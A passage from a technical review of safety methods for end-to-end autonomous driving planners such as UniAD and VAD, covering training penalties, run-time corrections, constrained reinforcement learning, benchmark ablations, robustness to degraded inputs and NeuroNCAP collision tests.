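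This correction is soft, because the solver balances clearance against staying close to the original plan. Suppose one waypoint is half a metre from a single filled cell. If the distance term is squared, the solver moves the waypoint to about 1.1 metres from the cell, so a car 2 metres wide would clear the cell's centre by 10 centimetres. Another vehicle on the road would fill many cells and usually shift the plan further, but the formula sets no minimum distance for the final plan.

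For a waypoint deep inside a large vehicle, the pushes can cancel out. The waypoint at 30 metres lies near the middle of the truck, with filled cells on all sides. A path around the truck would have a much lower cost, but the cost barely changes with a small move in any direction, so a solver that starts from the original plan may get little guidance toward that path. The grid also covers too short a time. Hu and colleagues predict occupancy for two seconds, while the plan covers three, so there is no forecast for the times of the last two waypoints. An older grid would work equally well for a stopped truck, but a crossing car may have moved several metres.

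UniAD's correction cannot account for a truck that is missing from the occupancy grid, and its cost function has no term for the edge of the road. But it does respond to the scene in front of the car, which VAD's penalties cannot do because they apply only in training, and it lowers UniAD's collision rate on recorded drives.

### Soft corrections and hard limits

A hard limit rejects or changes every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is in other ways. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes one form, called a safety layer.

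 The 2026 paper gives it as a small optimisation problem that the car solves at every step:

choose the action a closest to the network's action, subject to g · a + c ≤ d

Here c is the current estimate of risk, g is how much the action adds to it, and d is the limit. Suppose c is 0.3, each 1 m/s² of acceleration adds 0.2, and the limit is 0.4. If the network outputs 1 m/s², the estimate would be 0.5, so the layer lowers the acceleration to 0.5 m/s². It does this however large the reward for progress is. But the layer learns g from data, so it limits only the estimated risk. If the estimate leaves out the truck, the layer can let the car accelerate towards it.

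| | Training-time penalty | Soft run-time correction | Hard run-time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training | On every new plan | On every new plan |
| What it changes | The network's weights | The waypoints, or the choice among plans | The plan or action, whenever it breaks the limit |
| Can a plan that breaks the rule go through? | Yes | Yes, if other terms outweigh the cost | Not according to the system's own estimates |
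| Example | VAD's three penalties | UniAD's occupancy correction | The safety layer |

A rule applied at run time can still let dangerous plans through, even when its designers intend it to exclude them. In *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to give each candidate path a constraint value c between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), and a score r for its similarity to human driving. The probability of choosing a path is proportional to c · eʳ. If the planner must choose between an unsafe path with c = 0.1 and r = 4 and a safe one with c = 0.9 and r = 1, it chooses the unsafe path with a probability of 69%. Only c = 0 would exclude the unsafe path, and the function that produces c never reaches zero. In closed-loop tests at junctions without traffic lights, the collision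 constraint reduced the share of scenarios with a collision from 29.6% to 22.9%. In traffic-jam scenarios, the share fell from 36.9% to 30.5%.

The textbook planners that Look connected to UniAD's perception combine soft and hard rules. One samples many paths, discards those that would hit another vehicle's forecast position, and picks the remaining path that scores best on comfort, speed and clearance. Another discards every path on which the car could no longer stop before an obstacle. All sixteen planners collided less often per step driven than UniAD's own planner, but fourteen of them drove more slowly and completed less of the route. This result illustrates why designers hesitate to make every rule hard, although strict rules are not the only difference between these planners and UniAD's. A hard limit also needs a fallback for when no available plan satisfies it.

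*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines training-time and run-time methods by adding safety constraints during training and steering the planner towards safe paths while it generates them. On NAVSIM, it produced 48% fewer plans with a score of zero than DiffusionDrive, an earlier diffusion planner, but about half of these failures remained.

### Constrained training

Some researchers avoid choosing penalty weights by hand. They use reinforcement learning, in which a driving policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The standard framework for safety is the constrained Markov decision process. It describes driving as a sequence of situations and actions, and assigns each step a reward, for example for progress, and a separate cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

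maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost under policy π, and d is the permitted cost.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains the usual solution. The algorithm combines the two goals into J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), where λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. After each round, it applies the update

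λ ← λ + α · (J_c(π) − d)

where α is a step size and λ never falls below zero. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the permitted cost and falls when there is room to spare. In the example of the parked van, one can start at λ = 0 and add half of the remaining violation each time. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.875, and approaches 2. The clearance rises from 1 metre to 1.25, then to 1.44, and approaches 2 metres. The algorithm has found the right weight for this scene without anyone having to guess it.

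This is an advantage over a fixed weight, but the constraint applies to an average. Suppose d allows one collision per 1,000 drives, and a truck stopped just after a bend appears in one drive out of 1,000. A policy that hits this truck every time, and never hits anything else, satisfies the constraint. An average can also hide differences between drives. According to the survey, the best solution sometimes mixes several actions at random to meet the limits exactly. For example, a policy could have twice the permitted collision rate on a random half of its drives and no collisions on the rest.

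The same problem arises within a single drive. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can break a rule at particular moments while its total cost stays below the limit. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that the probability of unsafe states remains too high for driving when training constrains only the expected cost. Recent driving research still uses averages. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adjusts its multipliers according to how far the average violation rate over the dataset exceeds a threshold, and puts most weight on the rule the planner breaks most.

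If the permitted expected cost is set to zero, a policy that meets the limit has zero probability of a violation, because costs are never negative. This guarantee covers only the distribution of situations in training, and an algorithm can only estimate the expected cost from a limited number of drives. If the policy cannot avoid every violation, the multiplier also keeps growing, because the update never lowers it.

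A more promising approach is to give each situation its own multiplier, λ(s), so that a dangerous bend can be weighted more heavily than an empty road. Hu, Chen and colleagues instead add a second constraint, which uses a network to judge whether the next few steps stay within safe states. Both methods address the averaging problem directly. But the multipliers still work by changing the policy during training, and they do not check the action it chooses in a new situation on the road.

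### Would more data make the rule hold?

It is partly true that a rule need not run in the car if the network has learned it well enough. Networks recognise vans they have never seen, so a planner trained on enough varied scenes might also keep its distance from them. In the example with one weight, adding scenes with narrower roads to the training data, and a second weight to the network, could produce 2 metres of clearance on both streets. Penalties like VAD's also reduce collisions on recorded drives that the network did not see in training.

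Constraints used only in training can be enough when the car faces very few possible situations. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with one obstacle and only ten possible positions for the car. They report that constrained training can produce a model that obeys the rules even when some of the training examples break them, and anyone can confirm this by checking all ten positions. There are far too many possible camera images to check a driving network this way, so evidence that it obeys the rules has to come from samples.

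Passing every test sample provides weaker assurance than one might expect. If a planner breaks no rule in n independent tests, its true violation rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. The usual nuScenes test has 4,819 samples, so a perfect result would still be compatible with a violation rate of 0.06% per plan, or one violation every 13 minutes at two plans per second. Many of these violations would be harmless, because the next plan might correct them. But the samples come from a small number of continuous drives and are far from independent, which makes the true assurance weaker still.

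The calculation also assumes that the car will meet the same mix of situations as in the test. The car's own plans can lead it into situations outside that mix, and the test may not include rare events. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) cites studies in which driving networks relied on statistical patterns instead of the traffic facts that determine safety, so they performed well on familiar routes but not on rare ones. This conclusion supports the rule-based guard that the paper proposes, which is a reason for caution, but it is also consistent with the weaknesses of imitation learning. Guan and colleagues find that most public research on end-to-end driving offers better test results rather than formal guarantees, and that methods for proving properties of such large networks are much less developed than benchmarks.

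More data and hard limits help with different failures. Training on more trucks may help UniAD detect one it would have missed, but a hard limit based on UniAD's own forecasts cannot. If UniAD detects the truck but still plans a path through it, more data makes this mistake rarer, while the hard limit rejects the plan whenever the forecast puts the truck in that path.

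## Experiments on recorded drives

UniAD's correction and VAD's penalties reduce collisions without ruling them out, so their value depends on how large the reduction is. Researchers can measure the reduction easily on recorded drives by removing one part of a network or damaging one of its inputs, running the network on nuScenes and scoring its plans. Collision rates are low, and on the usual 4,819 test samples, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about five plans.

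In their main results, Hu and colleagues report a collision rate of 0.31% for UniAD, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead, compared with 0.71% for the older ST-P3 and 0.33% and 0.43% for two planners that use lidar. VAD reports 0.22%, but uses a scoring method that tends to give lower numbers. Even within the UniAD paper, the rate for the complete design varies between experiments, from 0.31% to about 0.53%. Only differences within a single experiment are therefore informative.

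### Connecting the tasks

Hu and colleagues trained several reduced versions of UniAD to find out which tasks help the planner. In the version with separate heads, all tasks share the BEV features, but the planner receives nothing from the other tasks.

| Version | Average distance error (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks, separate heads | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Planning only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
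| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasts and planning, connected | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five tasks, connected | 1.004 | 0.430 |

Connecting the tasks cut the collision rate by more than half. Better tracking does not explain the drop, because the tracking score was almost the same with separate heads (0.356) as in the full design (0.358). Forecasts improved, and the average error of the best forecast path fell from 0.858 to 0.728 metres. Forecasting depends on the earlier modules. Its error was 0.815 metres when Hu and colleagues trained it alone, 0.751 with tracking and 0.736 with tracking and mapping.

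The version with separate heads planned worse than the version trained only to plan, so training on extra tasks did not by itself help this planner. Weng and colleagues found the opposite in PARA-Drive, where the planner did worse without the occupancy or motion head. The two networks differ in too many details to identify the cause of the disagreement, but it is a reason not to generalise from either result.

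The largest single improvement came from adding occupancy, which lowered the collision rate from 0.717% to 0.430% but the distance error by only 1 centimetre. Occupancy gives the network more to learn from and also supplies the grid for UniAD's run-time correction. This comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Penalties compared with the run-time correction

A second experiment does separate the training penalty from the correction. Hu and colleagues started with a planner that attends to the BEV features, added the collision penalty to its training, and then switched on the correction.

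| Planner | Collisions at 1 s (%) | At 2 s (%) | At 3 s (%) | Distance error at 1 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| Penalty in training | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Penalty and run-time correction | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.54 |

At three seconds, the penalty removed about an eighth of the collisions, and the correction removed about a quarter of those that remained. On 4,819 samples, that would be roughly 76 colliding plans with neither, 67 with the penalty alone, and 51 with both. Another training run could plausibly change the penalty's reduction of about nine plans. The correction's advantage over the penalty was clearest at one second, where it more than halved the collision rate, but at two seconds the penalty reduced the rate more.

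The correction also increased the L2 distance error at one second by 10 centimetres, because it moves the plan away from the human driver's path. This deviation raises the error even when the new path is safer.

Moving the plan can create other dangers. Li and colleagues measured how often plans crossed the road edge when UniAD's public release ran with and without the correction. The correction lowered the average collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, adding more than 50 crossings for every collision it removed. Not every crossing is dangerous, because some of the marked road edges in nuScenes are drivable and human drivers cross them too. The increase is still much too large to ignore, and it would be expected from a cost function that includes other vehicles but not the road edge.

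Jiang and colleagues tested VAD's three penalties separately and together:

| Penalties in training | Average distance error (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Road boundary only | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Lane direction only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Collision only | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The collision penalty, the only one that concerns other road users, reduced collisions least. At three seconds, however, it gave the best result of the three single penalties (0.44%, against 0.52% with none). Neither ranking deserves much weight because the effects are small. All three penalties together lowered the average by 0.06 percentage points, or about three plans.

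Other changes to VAD had effects of similar size or larger. Without the connection between the ego query and the map queries, the rate rose to 0.29% even with all three penalties. A version that represented the map as a grid of pixels instead of lines had a rate of 0.39%, compared with 0.26% for the matching version with lines. Giving the planner the car's own speed and other motion data lowered the rate from 0.22% to 0.14%, a larger drop than the three penalties produced.

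Training with a boundary penalty also did not keep all of VAD's plans on the road. In Li and colleagues' tests, 5.18% of the plans from VAD's public release crossed a road edge at three seconds, compared with 3.63% for UniAD without its correction. UniAD is trained without a boundary penalty, but the networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the penalty is useless.

### Damaged images and position data

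Removing part of a system shows what that part contributes when the input is good. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when perception gets worse. They ran six trained networks on nuScenes images with artificial fog, snow, brightness changes or pixel noise. Another condition combined motion blur with errors in the car's measured position and heading, typically 1 metre and 2 degrees.

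They then let the networks adapt during the drive. After each frame, their method adjusts a small set of weights, about 30,000 of 132 million in UniAD. The adjustments aim to make the perception scores more decisive and to make the plan from the previous frame agree with where the car actually went. The method discards any adjustment that does not improve this agreement. The table gives the average collision rate in per cent, first with damaged input and then after adaptation.

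| Input | UniAD | ST-P3 | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.08 (adapted) |
| Fog | 0.32 → 0.31 | 5.38 → 3.15 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| Brightness | 0.33 → 0.32 | 2.42 → 2.11 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Snow | 0.97 → 0.84 | 6.58 → 3.43 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| Blur and position errors | 1.30 → 0.32 | 3.08 → 2.35 | 0.76 → 0.61 |

Fog and brightness changes hardly affected UniAD, but snow more than tripled its collision rate. Blur with position errors raised the rate more than fourfold, and a milder version, with errors of 20 centimetres and half a degree, raised it to 0.85%. Snow also increased the distance errors, from 0.94 to 1.18 metres for UniAD and from 3.28 to 7.69 metres for ST-P3. Adaptation reduced them to 1.13 and 6.54 metres.

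With pixel noise, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. ST-P3's rate rose from 1.61% to 5.13% and fell to 4.03% with adaptation. SparseDrive's rose from 0.30% to 1.30% and fell to 0.85%. SparseDrive's rate on clean images is much higher here than in the table because the scoring method is different.

Damage to the input therefore affects the plan in SparseDrive as well as in the older networks, though the experiment does not show how. Snow on the lens can hide a truck from the detector, but it also alters the BEV features that UniAD's planner uses directly.

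Adaptation may help less on the road than on recorded drives. In a recorded drive, a human steered the car, so its actual path gives the network a competent driver's correction after each frame. When a car follows its own plans, a bad plan can produce the motion that the method then treats as evidence. However, in a small closed-loop test on ten routes, Fang and colleagues found that adaptation improved the driving scores of all five networks they tried, so the benefit does not depend entirely on a human driver.

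A smaller distance error did not always mean fewer collisions. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD using only agreement with past motion, its distance error under pixel noise fell from 1.38 to 1.29 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. The mismatch was clearer in CoIRL-AD, a 2025 planner that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Snow barely changed its distance error (0.63 to 0.64 metres) but almost tripled its collision rate (0.18% to 0.53%).

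Perfectly clear images can also cause trouble if they come from an unfamiliar place. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on drives in Boston, where it then had a collision rate of 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the rate was between 0.10% and 0.51%, and the distance error rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32. This is covariate shift without any damage to the sensors. In the Singapore scenes with the most interaction between vehicles, less than 5% of the Singapore test data, the collision rate was 1.15%. (With artificial brightness changes, it was only 0.19%. Damaged images are unlikely to make driving safer, so this set of scenes is probably too small for precise comparisons.)

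### When the cameras fail

Delcore (2026), in *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, tested UniAD and ST-P3 under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light and failed cameras. When the cameras failed, UniAD produced no detections, while ST-P3 produced false ones. These failures need different safeguards. Without detections, UniAD's correction has no obstacles to steer away from. A planner that responds to falsely detected vehicles may brake or swerve without cause.

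Total failure is easier to notice than one missed truck. Delcore trained a separate program to estimate, from the network's intermediate outputs, how much riskier the driving had become. Outputs from the network's early stages were the most informative, which suggests that a monitor should not rely on the final plan alone. Programs trained on severe damage worked reliably on milder damage, but those trained on mild damage failed badly on severe cases.

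### Noise between the modules

Damaged images affect every part of a network at once, so to study the connections between modules, researchers can add noise to the queries that one module passes to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with UniAD in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*. They used adversarial noise, small changes calculated to maximize the network's errors. In the strongest version, they added noise to the images, the tracked-object, map and motion queries, and the ego query, and adjusted all five sets of noise together over ten rounds.

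| Noise | Tracking recall | Average distance error (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| One pattern for all images | 0.095 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| A separate pattern for each image | 0.051 | 2.90 | 2.27 |
| Images and four kinds of query | 0.051 | 5.37 | 4.33 |

Wang and colleagues say the severe planning errors occurred because errors accumulated from module to module. The tracking figures complicate this explanation. With one noise pattern for all images, the tracker lost almost four fifths of the objects it had previously found, yet the collision rate rose by only 0.13 percentage points, or about six plans. The planner may have recovered the missing objects from the BEV features, as Hu and colleagues would expect, or most of the lost objects may not have mattered because the car only had to continue along an open road.

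The last two rows have the same tracking recall, but the collision rate is almost twice as high in the last row. More missed objects cannot explain the additional collisions. Noise in the ego query probably contributes, since this query goes almost directly to the planner. An error there does not need to propagate through perception and prediction.

Because Wang and colleagues disturbed all the connections at once, their results cannot show which one matters most. *RobustE2E* (2024) comes closer to showing this by adding noise to one module at a time. Noise in one module worsened all later tasks, planning recovered little of the loss, and perception was the most critical target. Networks that connected many tasks were also more robust than a simpler design.

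This is the most direct evidence of error propagation from these experiments, but the ranking of modules is less certain. Noise in perception passes through more later modules than noise in prediction, so it can cause harm at more points. The experiments also used the same numerical limit for changes to images and to internal features, because there was no established way to choose a fair limit for features. A change of 0.2 may be tiny for one set of features and large for another.

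The thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* reports a different ranking for a system that first detects the lane and then predicts a steering angle. The steering predictor was the main point of failure, and attacks on lane detection needed much larger changes to have a comparable effect. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial noise had a negligible effect on steering. Adversarial attacks therefore show how badly a network can fail, but they are a poor way to estimate how often ordinary perception errors will change its plan.

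### Planning without cameras

All of these experiments rely on the collision rate and the distance error. Zhai and colleagues had already shown that a small network without cameras can match full systems on these scores, but its inputs included the car's past path. Li and colleagues removed that input because a human driver had produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the command to turn or go straight and the car's ego status, which consists of its speed, acceleration and yaw angle (its heading).

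Li and colleagues then scored several planners with the same program, leaving out UniAD's run-time correction. In the public releases of UniAD and VAD, ego status does not go directly to the planner, but it does enter the BEV features. Li and colleagues therefore also trained versions without any ego status.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | Average distance error (m) | Average collision rate (%) | Kerb crossings at 3 s (%) |
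|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 3.99 |
| UniAD | BEV features | 0.66 | 0.62 | 3.63 |
| UniAD | BEV features and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 3.24 |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 7.00 |
| VAD | BEV features | 0.72 | 0.54 | 5.18 |
| VAD | BEV features and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 5.06 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | Planner | 0.35 | 0.37 | 6.60 |
| Straight on at current speed | Used directly | 0.83 | 1.08 | 15.7 |

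Ego-MLP had the same collision rate as the best version of UniAD and a lower distance error. VAD with cameras but no ego status collided about as often as a rule that continues straight ahead. UniAD and VAD were better than Ego-MLP at staying on the road, which the two standard scores do not measure.

Ego-MLP's result shows that the test does not require cameras, but UniAD and VAD might still benefit from theirs. Li and colleagues checked this by corrupting the inputs to the version of VAD whose planner receives ego status. With blank images, its detection and map scores fell to zero, but its average distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, the same rate as the public release of VAD with working cameras and no ego status in the planner.

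Blank camera images almost doubled the collision rate at three seconds, from 0.67% to 1.21%, so the cameras did matter. Milder damage did not raise the rate. Artificial rain reduced the map score from 47.0 to 13.0, but the collision rate fell slightly, to 0.29%. Changing the reported speed had a far greater effect. When Li and colleagues halved it, the distance error rose to 3.19 metres and the collision rate to 1.71%. The planner followed the false speed even though the camera images were intact and showed the scene correctly.

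VAD might have reacted more strongly to the rain if its planner had not used ego status. UniAD's sensitivity to snow in Fang and colleagues' tests suggests this, although the two studies damaged the images differently. Li and colleagues also found that their own simple planner learned BEV features mainly for the area ahead of the car when it had no ego status. With ego status, the strongest features were close to the car and often behind it, where they provide little information about the road ahead.

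### How a plan can pass without detecting the truck

A recorded car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a truck that has stopped 25 metres ahead. The human driver has seen the truck and is already braking at 2.5 m/s². A network without cameras receives this speed and deceleration. If it assumes that the braking will continue, it plans to be 18.75 metres ahead after three seconds:

10 · 3 − ½ · 2.5 · 3² = 18.75

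The plan stops short of the truck, matches the human path and passes the test. The network had no information about the truck, but its input includes the reaction of the driver, who was aware of it.

When the network drives the car on the road, no human has started to brake. The network receives a speed of 10 metres per second and an acceleration of zero, so it plans to be 30 metres ahead after three seconds, which is inside the truck. It causes a crash even though it has a perfect score on the recording. This is the same causal confusion as that of the driver at the red light, but here it also improves the test score.

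Such cases affect the average because nuScenes is mostly straight driving, where the car's current motion usually predicts the next three seconds well. The human drivers also never collided, so a plan that stays close to their path will nearly always avoid collisions, whatever information the planner used.

Average collision rates can make a useful perception task look harmful. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to their simple planner, its average collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. The rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns make up only 13% of the test data, so the increase on straight roads, from 0.40% to 0.91%, outweighed the improvement.

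Recorded traffic also distorts the collision score. When Li and colleagues set VAD's reported speed to zero, its plans barely moved the car, and 16.18% of them collided at three seconds. This is probably because the vehicles behind followed their recorded paths through the space where the car was now standing, whereas real drivers would usually have slowed down. The score can therefore count a cautious plan as a collision, just as it can pass a plan that ignores the truck.

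Ego status is still a reasonable input, since a planner needs to know the car's speed, and a low collision rate is still better than a high one, all else being equal. But we cannot tell from the score whether a planner is responding to the road or extrapolating the driver's response. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can encourage this kind of shortcut, and that when a unified network performs well, it may be unclear which part is responsible.

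Researchers have since changed both the planners and the tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* describes UAD, a planner that needs no hand-labelled 3D objects. Its collision rate at three seconds is 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD under the same scoring. UAD also did much better than VAD in a simulator, so its lead does not depend only on the nuScenes test. According to *GGDriver* (2026), benchmark designers responded to the ego-status results by scoring driving quality. Such scores can penalise a plan for leaving the road, but as long as the car does not follow the plan, each new sample still starts from a position and speed that a human driver chose.

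## Staged collision tests in a simulator

Recorded drives contain no crashes, so they show little about what a planner does when a collision is a few seconds away. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) introduced a closed-loop test of that situation. The name refers to Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars.

### How the test works

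The simulator starts from real nuScenes drives. For each drive, a network called a neural radiance field (NeRF) learns the 3D scene from the recorded images, then produces images from camera positions that the recording does not contain. Testers can also move a recorded vehicle by changing its 3D box, for example to place a car from the next lane at a standstill in front of the ego vehicle.

The simulation repeats four steps until the car crashes or the scenario ends:

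1. The renderer produces the camera images for the ego vehicle's current position.
2. The driving network converts the images, the car's motion data and a navigation command into waypoints.
3. A controller converts the waypoints into a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. A simple model of the car calculates its next position, heading and speed.

In the last step, the heading changes at a rate of v · tan(δ) / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles.

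Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 drives and designed the scenarios by hand. They removed all moving road users and put one vehicle back as the target. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering angle, it hits the target after about four seconds. There are three types of scenario:

- **Stationary:** The target stands in the ego vehicle's lane. The car can brake or steer around it.
- **Frontal:** An oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only reduces the impact speed, so the car has to steer.
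- **Side:** The target crosses from the side. The car can brake, or steer slightly and speed past.

Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the target's position, angle and speed.

Four seconds' warning leaves ample time to brake. A car travelling at 36 km/h towards a stationary target would be 40 metres away, and braking gently at 1.25 m/s² would stop it just in time. Even if the car reacted only two seconds before impact, braking at 2.5 m/s² would be enough.

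The score for each run is 5 if the car avoids a collision. Otherwise it is

score = 4 · max(0, 1 − vᵢ / vᵣ)

where vᵢ is the relative speed at impact and vᵣ is what that speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Suppose two cars approach each other at 10 metres per second each, so vᵣ is 20. If the ego vehicle stops but the other car still hits it, vᵢ is 10 and the score is 2.

### UniAD, VAD and a braking rule

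Ljungbergh and colleagues tested the public releases of UniAD and VAD with and without UniAD's run-time correction, which pushes waypoints away from predicted occupancy. VAD has no occupancy grid, so they made one from its forecasts.

They also tested a simple braking rule. The car holds its speed until the network detects an object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 metres of the car's centre line, then brakes. One version used UniAD's detections and the other used VAD's.

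| System | Average collision rate (%) | Stationary (%) | Frontal (%) | Side (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 88.6 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 0.73 |
| VAD, no correction | 92.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 0.66 |
| UniAD with correction | 68.7 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 1.84 |
| VAD with correction | 50.7 | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 69.9 | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 2.65 |
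| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 68.7 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 2.67 |

Without the correction, both networks usually drove into the target, even a stationary one. The correction helped UniAD mainly in the stationary scenarios and made almost no difference in the side scenarios. VAD improved in all three types of scenario, possibly because its makeshift grid marks every path another vehicle might take as equally likely. The grid therefore tends to overestimate the occupied space, which makes the correction more cautious.

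With the braking rule, the car rarely hit a stationary target but collided in every frontal and side run. Braking cannot prevent the frontal collisions, but it made them less severe, and the rule's frontal score of about 1.8 was higher than corrected UniAD's 0.66. In the side scenarios, the rule probably reacts too late because it uses only the target's current position. A target crossing at 5 metres per second enters the 2-metre zone 0.4 seconds before it reaches the centre line.

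### Did the networks see the target?

To find out whether perception had failed, Ljungbergh and colleagues measured recall, the share of moments at which the network's detections included the target.

| Scenario | Network | Recall at 5–15 m (%) | At 15–25 m (%) | At 25–35 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | UniAD | 97 | 98 | 89 |
| Stationary | VAD | 100 | 96 | 70 |
| Frontal | UniAD | 83 | 97 | 90 |
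| Frontal | VAD | 96 | 97 | 70 |
| Side | UniAD | 92 | 96 | 65 |
| Side | VAD | 90 | 64 | 44 |

The stationary scenarios show most clearly that the planner did not use information from perception that was sufficient to avoid most of the crashes. Both networks detected the target at least 96% of the time within 25 metres, but without the correction they hit it in about nine runs out of ten. The braking rule avoided it in more than 90% of runs with the same detections. The correction, which uses only the network's own outputs, also removed more than half of these collisions.

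The evidence is weaker for the other scenarios. The braking rule never prevented a collision in them, so its results cannot show that the detections were good enough. In the side scenarios, VAD often missed the target beyond 15 metres, partly because its grid extends only 15 metres to each side. Forecasts were even less reliable. When a crossing target was 15 to 25 metres away, UniAD correctly forecast the target's position three seconds ahead in 63% of cases, and VAD in 51%. Perception and prediction errors may therefore have caused some of the side collisions.

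The recall measure is also lenient, because it counts a detection if its box overlaps the target at all or if its centre is within 2 metres of the target's centre. A box 1.9 metres too far to the side would count, even though it could make the lane look almost clear. The braking rule shows that this precision is enough for deciding to brake, but steering closely past a vehicle requires more.

Average recall also does not show whether the network detected the target in the runs that ended in a crash. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, checked this for two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They counted a target as detected if recall between 5 and 35 metres was at least 50% in that run. By this standard, SparseDrive had detected the target in 95.8% of its collisions and DiffusionDrive in 95.9%.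 With a stricter threshold of 70%, the figures were 92.5% and 89.3%. Some of these detections may have been inaccurate, but few crashes involved a target that the network had missed altogether.

### What the result implies about VAD's penalties

Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the crashes to covariate shift between the training data and the staged scenarios. Penalties during training should make VAD's plans agree with its own perception and forecasts, but the researchers conclude that this agreement "does not generalize well" to such scenarios.

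Their reading is plausible, because VAD was trained on nuScenes, which has few examples of a car still heading for a collision. The penalties may have prevented some crashes, but the test does not measure how much they helped, because it does not include a version of VAD trained without them. The result does show that a network trained with a collision penalty can still hit a stationary vehicle in 96% of runs, even though it detects that vehicle almost every time.

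### How the correction failed

Even with the correction, UniAD hit the stationary target in about a third of runs. Some of these were glancing collisions. The correction does not properly account for the ego vehicle's size, so it sometimes moved the path too little for the whole car to pass.

A more dangerous failure occurs because the correction moves each waypoint separately. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second has planned waypoints 25 and 30 metres ahead, with a stopped car centred between them. The correction might move the nearer waypoint back to 23.5 metres and the farther one forward to 31.5 metres. Both are now farther from the stopped car, but the plan requires driving through it at 16 metres per second to cover the 8 metres between waypoints in half a second. Ljungbergh and colleagues show runs in which the correction pushed waypoints to the wrong side of the target,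 and the car steered into it and accelerated just before impact.

The correction can also spoil plans that were already safe. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseDrive*, tested it on recorded drives with a stricter collision measure than the usual half-metre grid. UniAD's average collision rate rose from 0.25% without the correction to 0.61% with it. This is compatible with the benefit in the simulator, because most uncorrected plans in NeuroNCAP lead to a crash, while most plans in ordinary driving are already safe and leave little to improve.

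### Limits of the test

A network that drives well on real images could drive worse on rendered ones. To test this, Ljungbergh and colleagues ran both networks on rendered versions of the original 14 drives. The distance error three seconds ahead rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres for UniAD and from 1.01 to 1.16 metres for VAD. Detection scores fell from 0.490 to 0.489 for UniAD and from 0.449 to 0.413 for VAD. These differences are far too small to explain collision rates near 90%.

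The staged scenarios are harder to render than the original drives, though. Visible artefacts appear when another vehicle is very close or the ego vehicle moves far from its recorded path. These artefacts might disturb the features a planner uses without preventing detection, so high detection recall does not fully rule out a rendering problem.

The scenarios also leave out much of real traffic. There is no rain, and there are no pedestrians because the renderer can handle only rigid objects. The target follows a fixed path, whereas a real oncoming driver might steer back into the correct lane. With no other moving traffic, swerving is safer than on a busy street. The collision rates therefore measure how a system handles these emergencies, and cannot be used to estimate how often it would crash on the road.

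All systems use the same controller and a simple vehicle model that ignores friction, suspension and delays. A different controller could turn some glancing collisions into near misses, or the reverse. The choice of controller would matter less when the planned path runs straight through the target.

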